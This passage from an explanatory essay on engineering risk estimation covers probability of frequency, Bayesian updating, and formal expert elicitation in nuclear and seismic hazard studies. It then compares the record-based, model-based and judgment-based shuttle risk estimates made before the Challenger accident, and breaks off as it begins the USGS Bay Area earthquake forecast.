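With the two words separate, the question about confidence has an answer, because an analyst can spread probability over the possible frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick called this "probability of frequency". Suppose one engineer is sure that a pump fails 10 times in 1,000. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that it fails only once in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it has a defect and fails 91 times in 1,000. If someone asks for the probability that the pump will fail the next time, both should answer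 1 in 100, because

0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 91/1,000 = 10/1,000

As with Keynes's two urns, the single number doesn't show how much more one engineer would learn from a hundred test starts than the other. The single number can be calculated from the spread of frequencies, but not the other way round.

For a whole plant, each frequency in the set of triplets has a spread of this kind, so the risk curve becomes a family of curves. An analyst can then say, for example, that she is 90% confident that damage of £20 million or more will occur no more than once in 500 years. Kaplan later added that a probability alone is enough for a single event, such as a mission to Mars, but he considered probability of frequency by far the most useful format.

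### Three sources for one rate

Kaplan and Garrick use the example of a turbine that sometimes shuts down, or "trips", to show how to find such a spread from general engineering knowledge, the record of similar plants and the plant's own record. The analyst starts with what general knowledge suggests and revises it using the record of similar plants. The result describes how much the trip rate varies from plant to plant and becomes the prior for this plant.

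Suppose, for simplicity, that the turbine's long-run rate can only be one, two or four trips a year. The engineers expect from the design that 50% of such plants have the lowest rate, 30% the middle one and 20% the highest. They give this opinion the weight of ten plants, so it counts as five, three and two plants at those rates. They look up ten similar plants with long records and find three with the lowest rate, five with the middle one and two with the highest. Adding the two sets gives eight, eight and four out of twenty.

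In its first year, the plant has three trips. If trips happen independently at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of exactly three in a year is

r³ × e⁻ʳ / 6

where e is about 2.718. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by this chance, and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Trips a year | Prior | Chance of three trips | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 18% |
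| 2 | 40% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 4 | 20% | 19.5% | 3.9% | 29% |

After the analyst looks at the plant's own record, the average rate rises from 2 a year to 2.4. As with an actuary's credibility formula, the answer falls between the rate for the class and the plant's own rate of 3.

The posterior combines a judgment about the design with two frequencies, using a simple model of how trips occur, so it is hard to say which of the three kinds of estimate it is. The weight of ten plants was a choice, like the weight of the prior for the dam's gate.

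### Scenarios nobody has thought of

The engineer who forgot internal erosion at the dam would also have left it out of her triplets. Critics raised this problem with the reactor study, saying they worried more about the scenarios missing from its list than the ones on it. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove the list was complete but thought a serious omission unlikely. Lewis and colleagues added that no such list can be complete in a mathematical sense.

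One of Kaplan and Garrick's two answers was that every alternative to a reactor also has an incomplete list of possible accidents, so incompleteness alone cannot decide between them. This is correct, but the lists may not be equally incomplete. Engineers have run coal plants for much longer than nuclear ones, so they have probably already seen a larger share of the unexpected accidents that coal plants can have.

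Kaplan and Garrick's other answer was to add a final line to the list, called "other", for every scenario that nobody has thought of. This makes the list complete by definition, and the analyst can then consider what probability to give the last line. They thought there was always one piece of evidence for this, which is that no scenario of this type has ever occurred, because otherwise it would be on the list. They proposed treating this like any other evidence and applying Bayes' theorem, with zero as the number of past events.

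Engineers can learn little from a record of zero accidents, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Anna and Ben are estimating the yearly rate of unlisted disasters at a reactor. Anna gives equal probability to rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and Ben to rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They then learn that no such disaster has happened in 200 reactor-years.

| | Average rate before | Average rate after |
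|---|---|---|
| Anna | about 1 in 270 | about 1 in 850 |
| Ben | about 1 in 27,000 | about 1 in 27,000 |

Anna lowers her estimate after seeing the record, because 200 quiet years would be unlikely at a rate of 1 in 100. Ben's estimate barely changes, since 200 quiet years would be likely at every rate he considers. They still disagree by a factor of about 30, entirely because of their different priors.

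A record with no disasters can therefore support an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate were above about 1 in 67 a year, the chance of 200 years without a disaster would have been less than 5%. But the record can't show how far below that limit the rate is. Lewis and colleagues drew the same conclusion about core melts. Kaplan himself later made the point with laboratory mice. If 100 mice receive a dose of a chemical and none falls ill, the experimenter can rule out high rates of illness but can't tell how low the true rate is.

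When an unlisted scenario occurs, analysts add it to the list, as Kaplan and Garrick said, so the "other" line would show zero past events even if surprises happened every year. Counting the past accidents that were missing from the list when they happened would be more informative.

The statistician I. J. Good published a related method in 1953 and credited it to the mathematician Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind as the share of past cases whose kind has appeared only once. If a plant has had 50 faults, and 10 were of kinds that occurred only once, there is roughly a 1 in 5 chance that the next fault will be of a new kind. This is a frequency estimate for surprises, but it works for common faults and not for disasters, which are too few to count.

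Kaplan and Garrick's extra line is still useful because an analyst who has to put a figure in it cannot assume zero without saying so, though for rare disasters that figure is mostly a judgment.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers later gave the two halves of "probability of frequency" new names. The frequency describes aleatory uncertainty, and the spread of probability over it describes epistemic uncertainty. In a table of the meanings of "probability", Kaplan grouped "aleatory" with the statisticians' frequencies and "epistemic" with degrees of belief. The Norwegian risk analyst Aven (2010) describes aleatory uncertainty as the variation in a population of similar units.

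This works well for pumps and turbines, because plants have many of them. It is harder to apply to something unique. Aven considers a plant for liquefied natural gas near Stavanger, where it is difficult to say what a population of similar plants would be. He shows that analysts can leave out frequencies altogether and build an event tree from degrees of belief. In his example, they give a 0.5% chance of a gas leak, a 70% chance that a leak does not ignite at once and a 20% chance that it then ignites later. The probability of a fire or explosion that kills people is

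0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0007

Every number in this model-based estimate is a degree of belief, and Aven warns that such numbers can hide the assumptions behind them. At the real plant, an early analysis was done before the engineering studies. When a contractor repeated it with the design details, the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times the earlier figure.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the line between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge depends on the model an engineer chooses. That choice can also change the calculated risk. Suppose half of all pumps of a certain type have worn seals and fail 19 times in 1,000, while the rest fail once in 1,000. One engineer leaves the seals out of her model and treats each pump as failing 10 times in 1,000 by chance. Another includes the condition of the seals, which a mechanic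 could check by opening the pump.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen did not conclude that the distinction is pointless, because ignorance about something that several parts have in common can make their failures go together. If both pumps have seals from the same delivery, either both sets are worn or neither is. The first engineer multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 and expects both pumps to fail 1 time in 10,000. The second averages the two possibilities:

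1/2 × (19/1,000)² + 1/2 × (1/1,000)² ≈ 1.8/10,000

His answer is nearly twice as high, though each pump has the same average failure rate in both models. If the mechanic finds sound seals in one pump, the chance that both will fail drops to 1 in a million.

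## How did expert judgment become accepted evidence in nuclear and earthquake risk?

Reactor analysts relied on engineers' judgment from the start, but they often recorded only the resulting figure. If a table gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a valve sticks and cites "engineering judgment", a reader cannot tell whether the engineer had tested hundreds of such valves or none, or whether her colleagues would have agreed. The 1978 review of the *Reactor Safety Study* made this problem more obvious. The reviewers accepted the use of judgment but found the study's error bounds much too narrow, and nobody could correct such bounds without knowing how sure the engineers had been.

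In a 1987 review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick examined how risk analysts used expert opinion. Most analysts relied on the experts' common sense and made little use of specialists in obtaining probabilities from people. The reviewers thought common sense was not always an adequate guide, but they also found evidence that expert opinion could work well in practice.

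### The NUREG-1150 elicitation

By then the regulator was preparing NUREG-1150, a successor to the *Reactor Safety Study*. The new report assessed the risk of severe accidents at five American plants, and its first draft came out in February 1987. On questions that data and models could not answer, the project had mainly asked in-house experts and members of its own team. Peer reviewers strongly criticised this, according to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt.

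The questions put to experts were sometimes unclear. In one case, experts had to estimate how much internal pressure would burst the containment building at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. They divided their probability among five possible pressures, but Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that each expert understood the task somewhat differently. A weight of 0.2 on one pressure could mean a 20% chance that the building's true breaking point was there, or that the building would break at that pressure in 20% of such accidents. The experts chose the first meaning after a great deal of discussion.

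For the second draft, the project introduced formal expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from selected experts and combining them. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the new procedure as a response to the 1978 review and to a 1987 panel under Herbert Kouts. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The project team chose the issues that it expected to contribute most to the risk.
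2. It recruited about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, and looked for a diversity of opinion.
3. It wrote a statement of each issue, so that everyone on a panel would answer the same question.
4. Specialists trained the experts to express their knowledge as probabilities and warned them about common errors.
5. The experts prepared their own analyses and discussed them with the rest of the panel.
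6. Each expert then gave probabilities in a separate interview, with help in breaking hard questions into parts.
7. The team averaged the answers with equal weights, let the experts check the write-up and published the results.

The experts supplied about 1,000 probability distributions, or roughly 25 each. The panel on events inside the reactor vessel considered six issues. One was whether the heat of a melting core would burst a large pipe before the core broke through the bottom of the vessel. A burst pipe would release the pressure, so the vessel would be less likely to spray molten metal into the containment building when it failed.

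Suppose an expert breaks this question into parts. She gives an 80% chance that the pressure is still high when the core melts and, if it is, a 70% chance that the pipe bursts first. If the pressure has already dropped, she thinks the pipe will hold. Her answer is therefore 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If two colleagues say 90% and 10%, the average of the three is 52%, which is close to her answer but doesn't show how far apart the other two are. The project published the experts' separate answers as well as the averages.

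For some issues, project staff served as the panel instead of outside experts. Reviewers still received the second elicitation much better than the first. In the final 1990 version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission remarked that risk analysts routinely use expert judgment, and that the noteworthy part was the formal procedure for obtaining and documenting it.

### Livermore and EPRI

Meanwhile, earthquake specialists were finding that two careful elicitations could disagree. Large earthquakes are so rare east of the Rocky Mountains that geologists are unsure what causes them. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the regulator to assess how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard, where many nuclear plants stood. The regulator funded a study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and recommended that the power industry pay for an independent one. The Electric Power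 Research Institute (EPRI) carried out the industry study.

Both studies produced seismic hazard curves, which give the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Livermore covered 69 plant sites. Eleven experts each drew a map of earthquake zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occur in each zone, and five others provided models of how shaking weakens with distance. Livermore paired each of the eleven experts' input with each of the five's, making 55 combinations. EPRI covered 56 sites and used six teams of earth scientists for the zones, while its own analysts chose and weighted the models of shaking.

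By 1989 both sets of results were out. Livermore's mean hazard curves were significantly higher at most sites, but the medians were much closer. The difference had policy consequences and caused what Budnitz and colleagues call "considerable consternation".

One extreme answer can produce this pattern. Among the five dam engineers, a single answer of 1 in 1,000 made the mean nearly three times the median. Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to one of its five experts on shaking, especially at sites on rock. *A Proposed Approach to Seismic Scope Re-Assessment* (Sewell, 1994) lists the 1989 results both with four of these experts and with all five.

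The questions had also inflated the mean. Livermore's questionnaires used a standard formula for how often earthquakes occur:

log N = a − bM

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, and the logarithm is to base 10. The experts had to give values for a and b, and say how uncertain they were about each. Suppose an expert is sure that an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more happens once in 10 years, but unsure how quickly N falls as M rises. Either of the first two rows in the table would fit that belief.

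| a | b | Magnitude 4 or more | Magnitude 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.8 | once in 10 years | once in 2,500 years |
| 3.8 | 1.2 | once in 10 years | once in 40,000 years |
| 3.8 | 0.8 | four times a year | once in 63 years |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | once in 400 years | once in 1.6 million years |

If a computer picks a and b separately, it will also use the last two rows, which the expert would reject at once. This raises the average rate for magnitude 7 from about 1 in 4,700 a year, with equal weight on the first two rows, to about 1 in 250, with equal weight on all four, even though the expert's opinion about earthquakes hasn't changed.

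In 1992 and 1993 Livermore asked its experts again. Sobel describes the changes in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. Livermore replaced the questionnaires with interviews and gave each expert graphs comparing the old answers with recorded earthquakes. The interviewers asked how often earthquakes of two particular sizes occur, instead of asking for a and b. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower.

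This cut Livermore's mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, bringing the results closer to EPRI's much lower ones. New answers about how often earthquakes occur accounted for a factor of about 5, and new answers about shaking for a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Based on the lower figures, Sewell proposed a lighter earthquake review for 18 plants.

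The comparison with recorded earthquakes is a good reason to prefer the new answers for small and moderate earthquakes. There were few large earthquakes to check the answers against, so a sceptic could still object that the regulator asked again after getting inconvenient answers.

### The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee

In 1993 the Department of Energy, EPRI and the regulator set up a committee of seven, Budnitz and colleagues, to recommend a better method. The committee is usually known as SSHAC. Some sponsors wanted it to decide which existing study was right, but it chose to concentrate on future studies. It concluded that the differences between the existing studies came more from procedure than from earth science.

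Good evidence supported this diagnosis. Livermore's and EPRI's computer programs gave similar results when analysts fed them the same input, and Livermore's second round had changed the mean far more than it changed the experts' preferred values. But Budnitz and colleagues did not trace every difference between the two studies, and they acknowledged that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation, so their diagnosis was also an expert judgment.

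Budnitz and colleagues complained that in earlier studies nobody had clearly been responsible for the combined result. Experts had worked separately, with too little chance to question each other, and some felt that their answers had disappeared into a "black box". Budnitz and colleagues wanted one person or small team to take responsibility for each study. They described four levels of effort, and a sponsor could choose a different level for each issue.

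| Level | What the person or team in charge does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the published research and weighs the competing models |
| 2 | Also contacts the researchers who proposed them |
| 3 | Also brings those researchers together to debate |
| 4 | Organises a panel of experts who each weigh all the models, then combines their assessments |

They illustrated the levels with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. A geologist claims that old deposits in the nearby Wabash Valley show a large earthquake every 250 to 500 years. At Level 1, the analyst reads her paper. At Level 2, he asks her how she dated the deposits and why she thinks the earthquakes were large. If the bridge is the largest of its kind in the region and federal money depends on the answer, he might move to Level 3 and have her defend the claim in front of other specialists. The rest of the study could stay at Level 1.

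Budnitz and colleagues call a geologist who argues for a particular theory a proponent. At Level 4, panel members have to act as evaluators, who give each theory, including their own, the weight it deserves. This change of role can reduce disagreement. At the committee's workshops, experts who had to pick a single model of shaking chose different ones, but when the organisers asked them to divide their confidence among all the models, their weights were remarkably similar.

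Each evaluator also answers twice, first for herself and then for the whole informed technical community. The aim is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that specialists would hold if they had all seen the panel's data and followed its discussions. Budnitz and colleagues did not expect experts to agree on one correct theory and warned against forcing them to.

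The second answer was partly meant to deal with an expert whose views are extreme. If four evaluators think hardly anyone in the field would support the fifth's position, the person in charge can give it less than a fifth of the weight. Budnitz and colleagues thought equal weights would usually be fair after a thorough discussion, but did not want analysts to promise them in advance.

A National Academies review panel thought the committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful discussion can improve a study. It also objected that the recommendations seemed to cover more types of facility than the committee could justify and lacked a discussion of the full range of alternatives.

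The procedure did not guarantee stable estimates either. In a trial at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, it gave a higher hazard estimate than Livermore's revised study, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*.

### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke, who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, thought that experts' judgments should be weighted by how well they did on test questions. He described his method in a 1991 book, which the American committee used as a source. Each expert answers test questions from the same field before answering the real ones. The analyst knows the true values or will soon learn them, but the expert does not.

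For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers: one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If she judges her own uncertainty well, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below her lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. Suppose Clara and David answer 20 test questions:

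| | Ideal | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the lowest number | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the lowest and the middle | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the middle and the highest | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Above the highest number | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Information score | | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.97 | 0.012 |
| Share of the weight | | 99% | 1% |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck, fit the ideal pattern as badly as this expert did, or worse. David's ranges should have missed about two of the true values but missed eight, so his score is very low. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. David's were narrower than Clara's, but that barely helps him because his calibration is so poor. Cooke also sets a minimum calibration score, and an expert below it gets no weight.

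Suppose the real question is whether a containment building would burst below a certain pressure. Clara's answers imply a 30% chance and David's a 90% chance. Equal weights give 60%, while Cooke's weights give about 31%. Frank Knight had suggested in 1921 that an employer could judge a manager's next forecast by how the earlier ones turned out, and Cooke turned a similar idea into a calculation. The estimate still depends on judgment, but the weights are based on a count of how each expert's earlier answers turned out.

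Cooke's weights nearly always look better than equal weights on the test questions used to set them, which proves little. In 2008 the American decision analyst Robert Clemen ran a stricter test. He left out one question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and checked the experts' combined answer on the missing question. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, Cooke's would do better in nine or more studies about 21% of the time.

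Cooke replied that this test was biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight on that same question. In 2017 he and Abigail Colson used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was better calibrated on the remaining questions.

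This is fairly good evidence that the method makes combined answers more informative. The evidence is weaker for rare disasters, because experts can be tested only on questions with known answers. An expert who knows how pumps behave in ordinary use may be no better than her colleagues at judging what a melting core will do.

### Objections and replies

The choice of experts may decide the answer. To address this, the organisers of NUREG-1150 looked for experts outside their own team, and Budnitz and colleagues recommended peer reviewers who follow a study from the beginning. Budnitz and colleagues also compared the person in charge to a pollster and the panel to a sample of the field. The comparison is imperfect, because a pollster draws people at random and can check the forecast against an election result. A panel's answer can't be checked against the views of the whole profession in the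 same way, because the rest of the profession has not read the same files and attended the same workshops.

The field was also small. Kouts and William Kastenberg had each led a review of the first draft of NUREG-1150, and both sat on the committee that reviewed the second (Kouts, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1990, *Special Committee Review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Severe Accident Risks Report*). George Apostolakis served on that committee and later on SSHAC. Their experience was valuable, but they were not complete outsiders. Budnitz and colleagues admitted that reviewers who advise a study during its course lose some independence.

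Experts may also share a mistake, which averaging their opinions will not remove. Before the 1960s, for example, most American geologists would have given very little weight to the idea that continents move, so a panel could have represented their opinion perfectly and still been wrong. The usual reply was that training and debate make people examine their assumptions. Training does reduce overconfidence, but only partly. In experiments that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa began in the late 1960s, students gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed about 40% of the time at first, and still more than 20% after the students had seen their results.

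Other critics worried about false precision, since a mean with several digits can look like a measurement. The organisers responded by reporting whole distributions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned in NUREG-1150 that a few high but improbable values can dominate the mean, and it did not base its conclusions on means alone. Reporting the distributions worked well for readers of the full report, but a decision often requires one number. When Sewell proposed lighter reviews for some plants, he used a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes, so a single expert's extreme answer could still affect which plants qualified.

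### What the regulator accepts

In its 1996 guidance on a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected experts to "complement and supplement" data, analysis and experiments, not replace measurements with opinion. Some judgment was unavoidable because the Department of Energy had to predict how the repository would perform over thousands of years. The guidance described when formally eliciting expert judgment might be justified and which procedures would be acceptable.

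Federal regulations require an applicant to address uncertainty in estimates of the earthquake shaking a plant must withstand, using an appropriate analysis such as a probabilistic one. The committee's levels became the usual way to organise the judgments in that analysis. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, owners of American plants relied on Level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazards. Specialists have also used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

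Going into 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advice rested mainly on two guides. For earthquakes and other natural hazards, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) tells analysts to use its version of the SSHAC process in future studies. It says the aim is to represent the "technically defensible interpretations", whereas the 1997 report referred to the views of the informed community. The two can differ because a defensible theory may have few supporters.

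The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* in November 2024 and corrected it that December. The guidance applies to elicitations by the regulator's own staff, particularly on subjects without a specific guide, and leaves the earlier earthquake and waste guidance in place. It recommends elicitation when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is very uncertain or too complex to model accurately. Its ten steps include forming a panel, assembling the data, training the experts, obtaining and combining their judgments, documenting the process and having outsiders review it as it proceeds. It still describes the aim as representing the technical community's views.

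Neither guide is legally binding. The 2018 guide calls its process "an acceptable framework", so an applicant can justify using a different one. Staff who need a quicker answer about an equipment failure or a human error can use a shorter written procedure. The regulator introduced it because some of its programmes had been asking experts informally when operating records contained too little data.

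## Did risk practice ever keep the three kinds of estimate apart?

In 2009, fifteen years before the American nuclear regulator's general guidance on consulting experts, an international standard listed records, models and experts together as the usual ways to estimate a probability. IEC/ISO 31010 is a general guide to risk assessment from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical engineering, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011) reproduces its text, which describes three approaches:

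1. Historical data. The analyst finds out how often the event has happened in similar systems and projects this into the future.
2. Predictive techniques, such as fault trees and event trees. The analyst uses these when records are missing or inadequate.
3. Expert opinion, which the analyst collects through a systematic and structured process.

The drafters wrote that analysts may use the three kinds of estimate "individually or jointly", and their descriptions of the three overlap. They wrote that the numbers in a fault tree come from operating experience or published data, and that experts should consider all relevant information, including historical records and experiments. An expert who follows the standard has therefore seen the historical record before making an estimate, as the five engineers at the dam had.

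The drafters warned that an estimate from records is very uncertain when the event is rare, and that an event that has never happened may still happen. They also told users of fault trees to allow for several parts failing from the same cause. The same clause lists some formal methods for expert opinion but contains no warning about overconfidence or the choice of experts.

The 2009 standard partly replaced IEC's *Dependability management* (1995), a guide to analysing the risks of technological systems. The older guide covered physical harm to people, property or the environment, but not insurance or finance. Its three questions were the same as Kaplan and Garrick's. It used the term "frequency analysis" for estimating likelihood, while the 2009 standard uses "likelihood analysis and probability estimation". The newer term suits a standard for all kinds of organisations, because an expert's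 estimate for a unique event is hard to describe as a frequency.

IEC's *Risk management* (2019), the second edition of the 2009 standard, covers analysing data and developing models under separate headings. Its catalogue of techniques also separates methods for obtaining experts' views from methods for understanding likelihood. The likelihood group includes fault trees as well as Bayesian analysis, which can combine an expert's prior with recorded data.

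The climate panel's 2010 guidance, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, contains a similar list. Authors could base a likelihood on "statistical or modeling analyses, elicitation of expert views, or other quantitative analyses". A reader who sees that an outcome is "likely" cannot tell which of these they used, so Mastrandrea and colleagues asked them to include a "traceable account" of their evidence in the chapter.

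### Starr, Rudman and Whipple's four kinds of risk

A better-known division from 1976 looks similar but has a different last category. Chauncey Starr, Richard Rudman and Chris Whipple, who studied the risks of energy technology, distinguished four kinds of risk:

- Real risk depends on how future events actually turn out.
- Statistical risk comes from the available data on past accidents.
- Predicted risk comes from models that analysts build from historical studies.
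- Perceived risk is what individuals intuitively feel the risk to be.

For a new airliner, the statistical risk might be the crash rate of earlier models, which corresponds to the frequency estimate. The predicted risk might come from an engineer's fault tree, which corresponds to the model-based estimate. Both are estimates of the real risk, which nobody knows when the airline has to decide whether to buy the aircraft.

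Perceived risk differs from a judgment-based estimate because it includes the fear of a nervous passenger, who needs no expertise and may have no number in mind. An aircraft engineer who studies the design and then states a probability has no obvious place in the scheme. Equating "perceived" with "judgment-based" puts her in the same category as the passenger.

Two years later, an editorial in *Nature* objected to mixing records with theory. *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (Stark, 2022) quotes it at length. The scientist Lord Rothschild had proposed on British television a table of risks to let people compare the danger of a car accident with that of guerrillas seizing a nuclear reactor. The editorial replied that the risk of a car accident can be calculated from past events, but that the risk from guerrillas, like calculations from a reactor's fault tree, depends on a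 theory and is open to conjecture.

The objection is fair against a table that prints only the numbers. But a government with one safety budget has to compare the two dangers, and Rothschild's table could have included a column showing what each figure was based on.

### The space shuttle before 1986

NASA, the American space agency, had risk estimates for its space shuttle from records, analysis and judgment, and they differed widely. It needed them partly because it planned to launch two spacecraft with plutonium generators. The safety panel for those launches considered booster rocket failure the most likely cause of a catastrophe and disputed NASA's estimate of that risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. On 28 January 1986, before either launch, a booster joint leaked and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

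The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared the estimates in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The officer in charge of safety at the launch range had studied earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, so at that rate the chance that one would fail was about 1 in 25 per flight. He thought special care might reduce the rate for one rocket to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

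A 1983 study for the Air Force also used records and expected one booster failure in every 35 launches. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, relying on a Boston Globe report, put this at about ten times NASA's official estimate, which would make NASA's figure roughly 1 in 350.

NASA officials objected that the records were for unmanned rockets and that engineers took more care when people were aboard. The objection to the reference class was reasonable, and Feynman's allowance for special care partly met it. But it could hardly justify the NASA managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle. At that rate, as Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

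NASA had also commissioned analyses of the whole shuttle, but they relied on these judgments too. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that NASA required the analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data. The experts put a booster's chance of failing at 1 in 100,000, without a formal analysis to support the figure. The analysts concluded that NASA would lose a shuttle about once in several thousand flights.

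If everything except the boosters has a 1 in 4,000 chance of destroying the shuttle, and each booster adds 1 in 100,000, the total is about 1 in 3,700. If each booster instead adds 1 in 50, as the record suggested, the total is about 1 in 25. Using judgment instead of the record for this one input can therefore make the model's estimate nearly 150 times lower.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Chance per flight | Main grounds |
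|---|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer, as adjusted by Feynman | Failure of either booster | about 1 in 25 | Earlier solid-fuel rockets |
| Air Force study | Failure of a booster | 1 in 35 | Military and NASA rocket records |
| Early shuttle analyses | Loss of the shuttle | 1 in several thousand | A calculation that used NASA experts' opinions as data |
| Working engineers | Loss of the shuttle | about 1 in 100 | Judgment |
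| NASA managers | Loss of the shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | Judgment |

The estimates from the two groups who relied on judgment were further apart than the engineers' estimate was from the records. The same was true of the main engines. NASA's managers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer put it at 1 or 2 in 100.

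Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' history. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers seemed to have solved many of the problems, but he guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this meant one surprise for every 500 times an engine flew. The shuttle had three engines, but some failures would affect only one of them, so he concluded that surprises alone made the chance of a failed mission at least 1 in 500. His estimate combined a count of past failures with a judgment about future ones.

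### What NASA meant by engineering judgment

A 1985 NASA document defended the low figures by contrasting "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment". It stated that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also noticed that the officials rejected the record of earlier rockets while citing their own history of successful missions. He asked why managers and engineers disagreed so widely if engineering judgment was to replace the numbers. He concluded that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

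Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, and the 24 safe flights before it were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. The accident was much stronger evidence against the managers' estimate. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22% at a risk of 1 in 100, but only 1 in 4,000 at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

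Several flights before the accident had also provided useful evidence, because hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in their booster joints. On one, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that Kaplan later showed how a Bayesian analysis of such near misses could have revealed a much higher risk.

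NASA's distrust of calculated probabilities went back to the Apollo programme. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that analysts had entered deliberately cautious failure rates for each part, and the results were so pessimistic that they discredited the method. If a spacecraft depends on 20 systems that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 2%. If an analyst enters 1 in 100 for each system to be safe, the calculated chance rises to 18%. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* says instead that NASA stopped the analyses to avoid alarming the public.

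After the accident, a committee of the National Research Council found that earlier figures for the shuttle had relied almost entirely on subjective judgment, although relevant tests and engineering analyses were available. An appendix to the National Academies report shows how to use a failure record without applying it mechanically. It starts from a failure rate of 1 in 50 for a mature solid rocket motor, then compares the shuttle's design with earlier ones. The joint has a second seal, which suggests a lower rate, but the shape of its insulation suggests a higher one. Another appendix proposes that NASA express the overall risk as a single probability curve and publish it with the supporting evidence.

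Later analyses were much closer to the rocket records. One in the late 1980s gave a median risk of 1 in 78, and another in 1995 gave a range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. According to collectSPACE, a NASA study late in the programme put the risk at that point at 1 in 90 and found that the shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981, which would put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 9. The shuttle programme manager said there had been "no way to know at the time". Nobody could have known the exact figure, but two studies of rocket records had come much closer to that figure than the managers did.

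### How the San Francisco Bay forecast combined all three

In 1999 a working group of more than 100 scientists and mathematicians under the US Geological Survey (USGS) gave a single probability, 70% plus or minus 10 points, that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would strike the San Francisco Bay region before 2030. USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* explains how the group reached this figure.

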